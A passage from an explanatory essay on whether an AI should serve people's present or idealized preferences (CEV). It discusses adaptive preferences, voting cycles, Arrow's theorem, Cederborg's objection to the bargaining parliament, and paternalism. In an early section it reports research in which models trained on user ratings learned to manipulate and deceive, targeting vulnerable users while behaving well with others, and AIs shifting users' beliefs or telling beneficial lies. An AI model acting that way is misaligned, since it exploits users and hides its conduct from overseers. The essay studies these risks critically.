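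The hidden instructions had little chance to work, because the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so. Users in that group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A 1-point shift would not have stopped the bridge, while an open conversation with every supporter might have. But the open conversation is less manipulative, and few people would choose to have it.

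These results give little reason to dismiss present preferences in general. If most of the effect fades within months, a town could remove much of it by waiting between the campaign and the vote, or by voting again later. But waiting is a crude remedy, since people may forget the true arguments along with the false ones.

### Machines that change the wishes they serve

The ferry owner wanted a particular result. An AI trained to satisfy people may have a reason to change their preferences even if nobody intends it to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he will become a believer and want more. Suppose the AI tries to get the highest total of Bob's ratings:

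*U* = *R*(*θ₁*, *a₁*) + *R*(*θ₂*, *a₂*) + … + *R*(*θₙ*, *aₙ*)

Here *aₜ* is what the AI does in round *t*, *θₜ* is Bob's state of mind in that round, and *R* is the rating he gives the action in that state of mind. He rates the first conspiracy theory at −100 and each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds. The AI therefore converts him and then gives him what he wants.

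The obvious repair is to use Bob's original preferences throughout. That protects him if he starts out as a skeptic. But if he starts out as a believer, the AI will keep him that way, and will try to win him back if he ever loses interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Six are enough to show the range:

| Whose judgment the AI serves | What can go wrong |
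|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It makes people easier to please |
| The person's at the start | It prevents later changes of mind |
| The person's at the end | It turns the person into someone who approves of what it did |
| What the person's would have been without the AI | It can't help the person develop better preferences |
| That of one "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
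| That of every version the person could become, if all prefer its action to inaction | It may never be able to act |

They put CEV among the objectives that serve a "correct" version of the person. Choosing a version doesn't stop the AI from changing the real person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served the ambitious Derek would push him to become a poet and then keep him one, even though he was miserable.

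The mathematics also can't show which preference changes are bad. Suppose the AI coaxes Bob into exercise that he dislikes at first and later loves. The ratings could be the same as in the earlier example, yet many people would call this help.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. The average rating could therefore be high even if the most easily influenced people had lost control of what they wanted. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", a slower form of manipulation in which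 a system's aims become its users' wishes.

Some researchers have responded by changing the goal developers should pursue. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should regulate how AI affects the way people's preferences develop, not just try to satisfy those preferences. They want any changes to be free of manipulation and such that people endorse them on reflection, but developers would still have to define manipulation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that each system follow standards for its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a standard for assistants could forbid secret campaigning, and a developer could follow it without knowing what any user would want on reflection.

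Serving extrapolated preferences would not remove the incentive to deceive. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that an AI judged by outcomes could learn to tell beneficial lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They therefore include honesty among their proposed minimum standards. An AI that served only the preferences Bob would have on reflection would need such a standard when dealing with Bob as he is now.

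### Sour grapes

An AI could easily please everyone by teaching them to want very little. Hardship can also teach people to want less, without anyone intending it. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to ask why a just society should go by what people want if they adjust their wants to what they can get. Judged by the fox's preferences, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, but he has those preferences only because he couldn't get the grapes.

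Elster called this adaptive preference formation. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because adaptation happens without the person choosing it. The fox in the fable wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and one taste would correct him. But he might instead have just stopped wanting grapes, in which case he has made no mistake about them, and learning more about them need not change his mind.

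The economist Amartya Sen found signs of adaptation in a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were an especially deprived group. If a clinic treated whoever complained most, the widowers would get nearly all of the appointments. Hardship would have harmed the widows twice, by making them ill and by leading them not to ask for help. As in the bridge vote, some people's wishes would carry more weight because of what had happened to others, even though nobody had manipulated the widows.

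The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) describes a similar case in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*. Women in a village in a dry part of southern India were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about this until a government program encouraged them to see their situation differently.

Counting happiness, as Ng proposed, wouldn't solve the problem, because people can also learn to be content with very little. This adaptation is a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of well-being, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Sen and Nussbaum look instead at capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. On this approach, the women should have access to clean water whether or not they ask for it. They don't have to use it, just as someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. This is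 a reason to set aside their present preferences about the water supply, but not a reason to replace them with extrapolated ones.

### Sensible choices among bad options

In *Adaptive preferences and women's empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader (2011) accepts that some preferences of deprived people are a problem because they perpetuate that deprivation. But she warns outsiders against seeing such preferences everywhere, because people in hardship often choose sensibly among bad options.

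Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that she doesn't want her family's land registered in her name. She may have grown up believing that women shouldn't own land, or she may expect her husband's family to throw her out if she asks for it. In the second case, her judgment is sound. She would like to own the land and keep her home, but nobody has offered her both. We can learn little about her values from her answer, because it reflects what she thinks would happen to her.

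An analyst who treated her answer as defective would wrong her again, by discounting her judgment about options that hardship has already limited. If analysts did this to everyone in hardship, they would correct poor people's preferences but accept comfortable people's as they stood. She could also suffer for the analyst's mistake, since she might lose her home if officials registered the land in her name because an empowered woman would want it.

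Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains that Khader still wants institutions to intervene in cases of "inappropriately adaptive" preferences, using what she calls a deliberative perfectionist approach. It is perfectionist because it relies on an idea of what people need to flourish, and deliberative because institutions should decide together with the people concerned what to do. The woman could mention her husband's family in those discussions, whereas a machine that predicted her wishes from a survey might never get that information.

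Better options don't always change what people want. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate role after getting small loans meant to empower them. It argues that neither Nussbaum's account of adaptation nor the philosopher Harriet Baber's account of rational choice under constraints fully explains this, and it draws on recognition theory, which stresses people's need for the regard of others. If a woman's neighbors respect her for being an obedient wife, a loan may not remove the constraint that matters most to her. She may also value the role for its own sake, and it would be hard to tell from her choices alone whether she wants the role itself or the respect it brings.

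### History or reflection?

There are two ways to decide whether a suspect preference should count. Under a history test, it doesn't count if deception or deprivation produced it. Under a reflection test, it counts only if the person would keep it after learning more, including where it came from, and thinking it over. The ten voters' opposition to the bridge fails both tests, since it came from a lie and they would drop it on hearing the truth.

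The tests disagree if the bridge also has a design flaw that will close it within five years, and the ten would oppose it for that reason if they knew. Their actual opposition still comes from the lie about taxes, so it fails the history test but passes the reflection test. The reflection test seems better here, because restoring their old support would give them a bridge they wouldn't want if they knew about the flaw. Counting their opposition does give the ferry owner the result he lied for, but that result is no longer at their expense.

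Fred's request for box A shows the opposite disagreement. It passes the history test because he guessed wrong about the diamond on his own, but he would drop it at once if he knew where the diamond was.

Other cases are harder. Suppose a woman grew up in a strict religious community with no contact with outsiders. At 30 she lives elsewhere for several years, reads her community's critics, thinks about how her upbringing shaped her, and decides to return. A strict history test might reject her preference, but it would be hard to justify ignoring a choice she had examined so carefully. Now suppose Bob examines his belief in conspiracy theories for just as long and keeps it, but only because the AI also changed the standards he reflects with, so that he distrusts every source that contradicts it. To make the same objection to the woman's faith, an outsider would have to show that her standards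 are faulty, not just that her community taught them to her.

The history test has a different weakness, because everyone's preferences come partly from influences they didn't choose. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as forming through contact with tools, media and other people, so there may be no untouched preference underneath. To say that something influenced a person, we need to compare them with how they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues make this comparison with how the person would have changed if the AI had done nothing. In the bridge case, we can compare the voters with how they were a week before the lie. But a woman who has lived in poverty since birth has no earlier self to compare her with, and without poverty she could have had many different lives. The history test therefore works best for recent, specific influences and worst for lifelong hardship.

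### Does extrapolation remove the influence?

Whether extrapolation removes an influence depends on which improvements it makes. Adding knowledge would undo the effect of the lie about taxes and correct a fox who thought the grapes were sour, but it might not change what a fox wants if he has lost his taste for grapes.

Yudkowsky's other conditions could even strengthen an adaptation. He wanted to extrapolate people as if they "were more the people we wished we were". A woman who believes that good wives never complain may wish that she complained less, and an extrapolation that granted this wish would take her further from asking for clean water. He also wanted to model people as having "grown up farther together", which could reproduce the same pressure if she grew up further with the neighbors who taught her not to complain. The self-knowledge in Arbital's version might help if understanding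 why she wanted so little led her to want more, but she might understand it perfectly and still want little.

Designers could instead tell the machine to remove the effects of manipulation and hardship before extrapolating. As with the models of informed opinion, the result would depend on what they chose to change. For example, millions of religious preferences could disappear if they removed the effects of a religious upbringing.

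Fairness gives a more direct reason to correct the conditions. The town can punish the ferry owner, send every voter a correction and hold the vote again. The woman who turned down the land needs protection from eviction, and then someone can ask her again. In both cases the people give the new answer themselves, and nobody has to decide which of their beliefs and desires to disregard.

Preferences shaped by hardship are harder to deal with when the people who need better conditions have to ask for them. If a village votes on whether to pay for clean water, women who have stopped hoping for it may not support it, and the conditions that shaped their preferences will continue. Nussbaum would guarantee everyone certain basic capabilities, whatever they now want. A village could also install a pump for a year and then let the women vote on whether to keep it, once they had lived both with and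 without clean water. Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when people's options change, while preferences based on experience do not.

Some decisions can't wait for a trial. A seriously ill widow needs treatment this week, but a doctor can examine her without predicting what she would want on reflection. Such predictions are more useful when the decision depends on the person's values and there is no time to improve her options. For example, a court may have to divide an estate now among daughters who have never been allowed to own anything. If one daughter says she wants no share, the judge may reasonably doubt that she would say so in better circumstances. But the judge should first ask her in private what she thinks would happen if she accepted.

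## Are present preferences too inconsistent to count, and is idealization any better?

Even well-informed people whom nobody has manipulated can have inconsistent preferences. In an example from Arbital, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Whichever slice this person gets, they would rather have one of the others.

Someone whose preferences form a cycle can lose money without gaining anything. Suppose they have a slice of mushroom pizza and will pay a cent to swap any slice for one they prefer. They pay to swap mushrooms for pineapple, pineapple for onions, and onions for mushrooms. They are now three cents poorer and have the kind of slice they started with.

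Such a circle needn't come from ignorance. Suppose the person knows all about the three pizzas, and chooses between any two by asking which is better on at least two of three points:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom |
| Health | Pineapple | Mushroom | Onion |
| Price | Mushroom | Onion | Pineapple |

Suppose onion pizza beats pineapple on taste and price, pineapple beats mushroom on taste and health, and mushroom beats onion on health and price. Choosing whichever of two pizzas wins on more criteria is reasonable, but it produces circular preferences, and learning more about pizza wouldn't make them consistent.

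Arbital suggests four ways to help someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. You could serve the topping they pick when all three are on offer at once, or measure how much they enjoy each pizza and serve their favorite. You could let them choose for themselves and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Or you could work out what they would ask for if they understood circular preferences and knew they had them. It would be less helpful to refuse to deal with them until they became consistent, to serve green peppers because you like them, or to serve a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best.

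Only predicting what they would ask for uses an extrapolated preference. Offering all three toppings, or leaving the choice to them, relies on what they want now, and measuring enjoyment doesn't rely on preferences at all. Arbital adds that if their request would vary wildly with how someone explained the circle to them, the helper should go back to one of the other methods. Inconsistent present preferences can therefore still be useful, and a helper who tries to extrapolate may have to fall back on them.

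### Two prices for one mug

Circular preferences are an extreme case. Often a person's choice depends on how the options are presented, which psychologists call a framing effect. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. Other students first received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who were choosing and $7.12 for those who were selling, perhaps because losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one.

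That looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy ones, such as Mars bars, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but again we can't tell which snack was the right choice.

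Other inconsistencies are clearly mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because she misread a complicated tariff, we can assume she wanted to pay less. We can rank the tariffs by price regardless of what she thinks of them, but we have no comparable way to rank apples and Mars bars.

Framing matters for fairness because someone often chooses how options are presented. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". They have in mind the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete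 self-control, which is close to the standard used in CEV.

### Is there a consistent self underneath?

Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification. They argue that it assumes an "inner rational agent", as if each of us contained a person with perfectly consistent preferences who has to act through faulty psychological machinery.

To test this picture, they imagine an ordinary customer, Joe, who takes either cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and who knows everything anyone has ever published. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to say which is better overall, because no known formula converts health into enjoyment. In that case he will feel drawn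 to whichever is at the front, just as Joe does, and he makes no error in reasoning if he takes it. Perfecting Joe's reasoning might not reveal a real preference between cake and fruit, because he may not have one.

If SuperReasoner decided to be consistent and always take the cake, he would be inventing that preference to satisfy a rule, so the director would learn nothing about Joe from it.

The statistician Leonard Savage once revised his own preferences because they violated his theory of rational choice. In one choice, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people choose the same way. To see the inconsistency, picture each option as a draw from 100 tickets. In both cases, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever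 option he takes, so under his theory they shouldn't affect his choice. The other 11 tickets offer $500,000 on all 11 or $2.5 million on 10 of them in both cases, so his theory requires him to choose the same way each time.

Savage then asked himself whether he would trade a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2.5 million. He would not, and he concluded that his second choice had been an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this reasoning leads to the one correct answer. Savage settled the conflict by consulting his feelings about a third choice, because he trusted those feelings more. Someone who trusted their feelings about the long shot more could have revised the first choice instead. Both people would have made their preferences consistent through careful thought, but they would want different things.

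One reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It may be enough to hold that a person's preferences ought to be consistent, whether or not they already are deep down. But there is usually more than one way to make them consistent. Joe could do it by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit.

Sometimes one person has to resolve the inconsistencies in another's preferences. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and her only guide to the patient's preferences is a survey in which the patient gave contradictory answers about health risks. She could use a statistical model to turn the answers into a consistent set. Infante and colleagues accept this as a useful simplification, provided that nobody claims to have discovered what the patient wanted all along. An AI that made everyone's preferences consistent before acting on them would need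 the same caution.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes a choice economists face when people's behavior depends on framing. They can insist that what is good for a person must not depend on the frame, or treat the consumer as sovereign. Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner agent, wants to respect people's choices without referring to the preferences behind them. By his "opportunity criterion", it is good for people to be free to get what they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. So a cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit is better for Joe than one that sells only fruit, and nobody has to work out which he prefers. Infante and colleagues add that economists tend to address their advice to a benevolent planner. If we think of officials as working for citizens, we should ask what citizens want from them, and people who know that framing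 affects their choices may still want officials to respect those choices.

Opportunity is a good answer for pizza and cafeterias, where one person's choice leaves everyone else's open. It helps the villagers less because they can repair only one well, and whichever they choose, some of them lose the opportunity to have the other.

### When a group goes in circles

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose the 100 residents of a town have to choose between a coal plant, a gas plant and a wind farm. They rank the options as follows:

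| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| 33 | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| 32 | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Coal beats gas by 67 to 33, because the first and third groups both prefer it. Gas beats wind by 68 to 32, and wind beats coal by 65 to 35. Whatever the town builds, about two-thirds of the residents would rather have built something else. The philosopher Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century.

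If the town votes on two options at a time, the chair can decide the result by choosing the order. If coal faces gas first, coal wins and then loses to wind. If gas faces wind first, gas wins and then loses to coal. To get gas, the chair starts with wind against coal. Every resident has one vote in each round, but the chair has more influence than any of them.

Nobody in this example has made a mistake. The 32 residents who put gas last might do so because it would need a pipeline through a nature reserve. If everyone learned every relevant fact and kept their rankings, the cycle would remain, and so would the chair's power. Extrapolating people's preferences breaks a cycle only if it changes enough of their rankings, and more knowledge doesn't guarantee that. Learning more could even create a cycle, if the 32 had ranked gas second until they found out about the pipeline.

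Other ways of counting avoid cycles but have their own problems. Under a Borda count, coal wins with average support of 51%, ahead of gas with 50.5% and wind with 48.5%. But if the gas company withdraws, wind beats coal by 65 to 35. Whether the town prefers coal to wind would then depend on a third option it isn't going to build.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. If there are at least three options and two voters, no method can meet all of these conditions:

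- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting can produce cycles, so it fails Arrow's condition that the group's ranking be transitive. The Borda count fails his condition that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow's theorem, like May's theorem about choices between two options, applies equally to rankings from ballots and rankings from a machine's predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer extrapolated preferences to present ones.

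A possible way out is to count how strongly people feel, not just how they rank the options. A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) suggests that a theorem of Harsanyi's is more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. If a machine could measure how strongly each resident felt about each option, on a scale that meant the same for everyone, adding up the scores would always give a consistent ranking, because totals can always be put in order. Harsanyi showed that if each person and the group choose consistently under risk, and the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous, the group must be maximizing a weighted sum of its members' scores. But his theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get or how to compare one person's feelings with another's. Somebody has to settle both questions, and a town that had answers to them could add up present preferences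 just as well as idealized ones.

### Does discussion break the cycle?

The town could also talk the decision over. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. If discussion led everyone to see the decision as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, people who wanted wind would tend to rank gas second and coal last. Political scientists call preferences single-peaked if the options can be lined up so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Majority cycles are then impossible, and the favorite of the person in the middle beats every other option.

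In the town, the rankings of 68 of the 100 residents already fit the line from coal through gas to wind. The other 32 rank wind first and gas last. If 18 of them still ranked wind first but came to prefer gas to coal, gas would beat coal by 51 to 49. Gas already beats wind, so the cycle would disappear.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this effect in nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most people and calculated the share it fitted. This share rose by about 10 percentage points on average after a weekend of discussion. It rose by 13 points on the ten less prominent issues, but hardly changed on the three that people had already argued about a lot. It rose by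 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less.

These figures measure how close people came to a pattern that rules out cycles, not how many cycles discussion prevented. In computer simulations by List and colleagues, an option that beat all the others was more likely to exist when more people's preferences fitted a single line. They also cite research suggesting that cycles are rare in practice anyway. Some critics worry that a group must agree on a great deal before it sees an issue along one line, and that this leaves little room for people who see it differently. For example, a resident who cares mainly about the nature reserve doesn't fit well on a line that runs from cheap to clean.

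The discussion didn't bring participants to agree on what to do. Their first choices became more concentrated in only four of the 13 cases, and on average they became slightly more divided. But in eight cases, the option that beat all the others was different after the discussion, so present preferences and more considered ones often gave different results. The lack of agreement is discouraging for a proposal like CEV, which acts where people agree, although a weekend of discussion is a very small step toward what Yudkowsky had in mind.

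### Can one person know everything?

Extrapolated preferences can conflict just as present ones can, even within one person. Some philosophers hold that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you fully understood every life open to you. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, calls this better-informed self an "Ideal Advisor", who would have to understand those lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. Rosati and David Sobel doubt that such an advisor could fill this role. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable.

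Suppose Maya could stay in her mountain village or leave to become a surgeon. Reading about the two lives might not tell her what they are like, so imagine an adviser who lives both. If the adviser spends 40 years as a surgeon first, she may find the village dull. She can't experience it the way a contented villager who has never wanted to leave would. If she starts in the village, she may find the hospital unbearably frantic. She lives the same two lives either way, but the order could change which one she recommends.

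The obvious repair is to make the adviser forget the first life before she starts the second and restore all her memories at the end, but she would still need a way to weigh what she remembers. She would remember loving the village and thinking city people foolish, but also loving surgery and pitying the people who stayed behind. Whoever designed the process would have to give her a method for weighing these opposite judgments, or at least a temperament.

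Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. She argues that what is good for Maya has to connect with what Maya cares about. But learning what every possible life is like could change the adviser so much that she no longer cares about the things Maya does. Maya may also want to become a kind of person that her present motives wouldn't lead her to become. Yudkowsky's condition that people "were more the people we wished we were" addresses this last worry by using Maya's ideals as well as her current motives. The condition doesn't help if her ideals conflict, or if learning about other lives changes them.

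A defender of idealization could reply that an adviser doesn't need to be perfect. People choose careers without living every alternative, and an imperfect adviser might still choose better than Maya would alone. For small corrections, the order in which people learn things rarely matters. The villagers would avoid the arsenic whether they learned about it before or after they learned how far away the other well was. The objections get stronger as the extrapolation moves further from what people want now, which is also where CEV would differ most from simply informing people.

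The order in which people learn things affects their present preferences too. Maya may want to stay because she grew up in the village and has never seen a hospital. But nobody chose that order to decide what she should want, whereas a designer would have to choose the order in which her adviser learns things.

### Why idealize at all?

These difficulties might be acceptable if the purpose of idealization were clear. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch compares idealization to fixing a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, even a watch with a dying battery would be right, and you would have no such reason to fix it.

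Enoch asks subjectivists, who think that things are good for people because people want them, why we should go by what people would want instead of what they do want. The question applies to CEV because Arbital explains "right" as what an idealized version of the speaker would want. Subjectivists could reply that idealized wants give more plausible answers, but then they seem to be judging plausibility by some other standard. A designer who kept adding improvements until the results looked sensible would be building in their own idea of what is sensible.

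Although Sobel criticizes full information, he thinks subjectivists have a good answer. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The person would clear their palate between flavors and wouldn't take the test just after brushing their teeth. You can take these precautions without any opinion about which flavor is best, because they just make sure that the person is reacting to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste. Information similarly lets people respond to what an option is really like. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. She wants a marriage she would enjoy, and this one would make her unhappy.

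Enoch had already conceded that his argument was weaker against philosophers who openly revise our ordinary idea of value instead of trying to describe it. But he did not accept Sobel's defense, and he notes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that these philosophers still privilege some of our responses over others.

Even if Sobel is right, his answer, like the fairness argument about political ignorance, supports correcting people's beliefs but not changing their motives. Yudkowsky can say that Fred already wants to hate less. But that wish is a present preference, so it supports only changes that Fred actually wants. It doesn't support making the same changes to someone who is content to hate his neighbor.

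### Who writes the procedure?

Whoever decides which improvements to make, and in what order, influences the result. Analysts who predict informed votes face a smaller version of this problem when they choose which traits to hold constant. Yudkowsky tries to limit the problem by having the AI extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated". The programmers would write a first definition of extrapolation, and the AI would use it to find out what definition people would prefer. The AI could then replace the first definition, or replace itself with something else.

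This works if every reasonable starting point leads to the same result. But suppose one procedure teaches the villagers about the burden of carrying water before it teaches them about the graves, and another does the reverse. The first produces villagers who care most about practical needs and recommend teaching people about those first, while the second produces villagers who care most about the dead and recommend starting with the graves. Each group would approve of the procedure that produced it, so asking them couldn't settle which procedure was better.

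Yudkowsky considers the possibility that idealization could lead to different end points. The AI could survey them to see whether one stood out, and if none did, he would accept any that led to a good place to live. He concedes that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision, and adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also make a huge difference. The starting code would contain mathematical and technical choices, not instructions about political parties or who should rule Australia.

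Unlike the bird, though, the programmers may care about the result. If they can't foresee where a definition leads, they can't use it to get what they want, and their influence is much like the bird's. If they can foresee it, they are more like the chair who picks the order of votes. So the fairness of the procedure depends partly on how little the programmers know about the result.

That makes it awkward to check for errors. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and only answer yes or no. A single answer gives the judge little power over the future, but a judge who could keep saying no until a better outcome appeared would have much more. Arbital suggests a different check. If people's extrapolated preferences seem to agree on nothing at all, the designers have probably chosen a silly definition and should rethink it. But it warns against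 trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the one whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

### A fair rule that rewards cruelty

Arbital proposed settling disagreements within CEV by a method the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested for uncertainty about ethics. Each person's extrapolated self would have a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates would bargain before voting on what the AI should do. They would have to bargain as if one randomly chosen vote would decide everything, although the votes would not be settled that way. This gives minorities something to bargain with, and it seems fair because every delegate has one vote and the same supposed chance of deciding.

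The lottery example that Arbital credits to Thomas Cederborg comes from an objection to this parliament. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows that the parliament gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. A reviewer of his post suggests that the problem could arise with just some cake and five people, one of them a sadist who likes spanking. Suppose cake is worth 5 points to each of the other four, and each spanking takes 3 points from the person who gets it. The sadist cares only about spanking, and wants to spank each of the others nine times. If the five voted, the four would have cake and no spankings, for 5 points each.

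In the parliament, each of the four expects an 80% chance of getting cake and a 20% chance of getting nine spankings, which is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 27 = −1.4 points. The sadist offers them cake with two spankings each, which is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so they accept. The sadist prefers this deal too, because a 20% chance of giving each of them nine spankings is worth only 1.8 spankings. A sadist who wanted to give each of them 90 spankings could demand 18 each. The others will therefore give up more to someone who wants to do them more harm.

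In Cederborg's own, much worse example, a tiny number of fanatics want the AI to do as much harm as possible to everyone they consider a heretic. The heretics' delegates accept a lesser punishment for the same reason that the four accept spankings. A clever AI could always think of a worse maximum punishment, so the lesser one could be almost unlimited too. Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so better extrapolation wouldn't help. Idealization would prevent this outcome only if it made the fanatics stop wanting to hurt heretics.

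Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was more than enough reason to reject the random-vote assumption. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. But Cederborg points out that without the assumption, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Cederborg would instead have the AI ignore anyone's preference about Steve unless it showed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics would then have nothing to bargain with. This resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences, but it also gives each person some control over which preferences about them count. Cederborg thinks any AI that does what a group wants needs this kind of protection, including one that follows a majority vote. The wording of the rule would still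 matter a great deal. A fanatic might believe that punishing Steve will save Steve's soul, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as concern for his well-being.

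## Is it paternalistic to act on what people would want?

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's will for that person's own good. A fanatic who punishes Steve against his wishes, in order to save his soul, is being paternalistic. A critic could also call an AI paternalistic if it set aside what people want now because they would want something else on reflection. A defender of CEV would reply that the fanatic acts on his own idea of what is good for Steve, while the AI would act on Steve's.

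The charge of paternalism applies to only some of what an AI would do if it acted on what people would want on reflection. Suppose a village can repair either a near well or a far one, and it repairs the far one because most villagers would want that on reflection. This overrules the other villagers for the majority's sake, which may be unfair but isn't paternalistic. It becomes paternalistic when someone tells a villager who wants the near well that she is getting the far one for her own good, because she would want it herself if she thought about it longer.

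### Correcting means and replacing ends

Philosophers call paternalism weak when it corrects the means a person has chosen, and strong when it replaces the person's ends. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, a helper who hands him box B corrects his means. If she keeps the diamond from him because she thinks riches would spoil him, she replaces his end with her own. Philosophers also call paternalism soft when the person doesn't know what they are doing or isn't acting voluntarily, and hard otherwise. Giving Fred box B is soft as well as weak, because he didn't know where the diamond was.

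Replacing someone's ends sounds worse than correcting their means, but the new ends that extrapolation provides might be the person's own. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks where the standard for calling someone mistaken comes from, and compares two patients. One is a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood products on religious grounds. The physician gives them anyway during an operation, because most of society thinks such beliefs are mistaken. The other patient, Mr. R., broke his neck in a riding accident and can't move or breathe unaided. A few days later, he asks for his ventilator to be disconnected. He is fully able to make the decision. But two years earlier he had told his wife that she and their children mattered most to him, and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse the request because Mr. R. isn't thinking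 in terms of the values he has long lived by.

The physician's standard is external to the patient, while the intern's is internal, because it comes from what Mr. R. himself has valued. Ben-Moshe argues that internal paternalism is easier to justify, since it protects what the person really cares about. CEV is meant to use an internal standard for everyone. But Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating, or only through a nonrational conversion. Fred would accept the correction as soon as someone opened the boxes. A man who is content to hate his neighbor might accept the verdict of a kinder self only after such a conversion.

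The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought internal standards especially dangerous. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), he warned that people who claim to know what your "real" self wants can ignore what you say and force you to obey, while insisting that you are free because you truly chose it. Berlin accepted that it might sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good, but he objected to pretending that this isn't coercion. The Jehovah's Witness can at least see that the physician has imposed someone else's values, whereas Mr. R., if the intern gets her way, has to argue against a decision made in the name of his own values.

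She may also be wrong about whether Mr. R.'s earlier view or his current one is mistaken. He had never been paralyzed when he said he would always want to live, and he has been paralyzed for only a few days when he asks to die. She can fairly point this out and ask how his request fits with other things he wants, such as seeing his son get married next year. If he then changes his mind, nobody has overruled him, but if he doesn't, her only grounds for overruling him are a theory about who he really is.

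### From short to long distance

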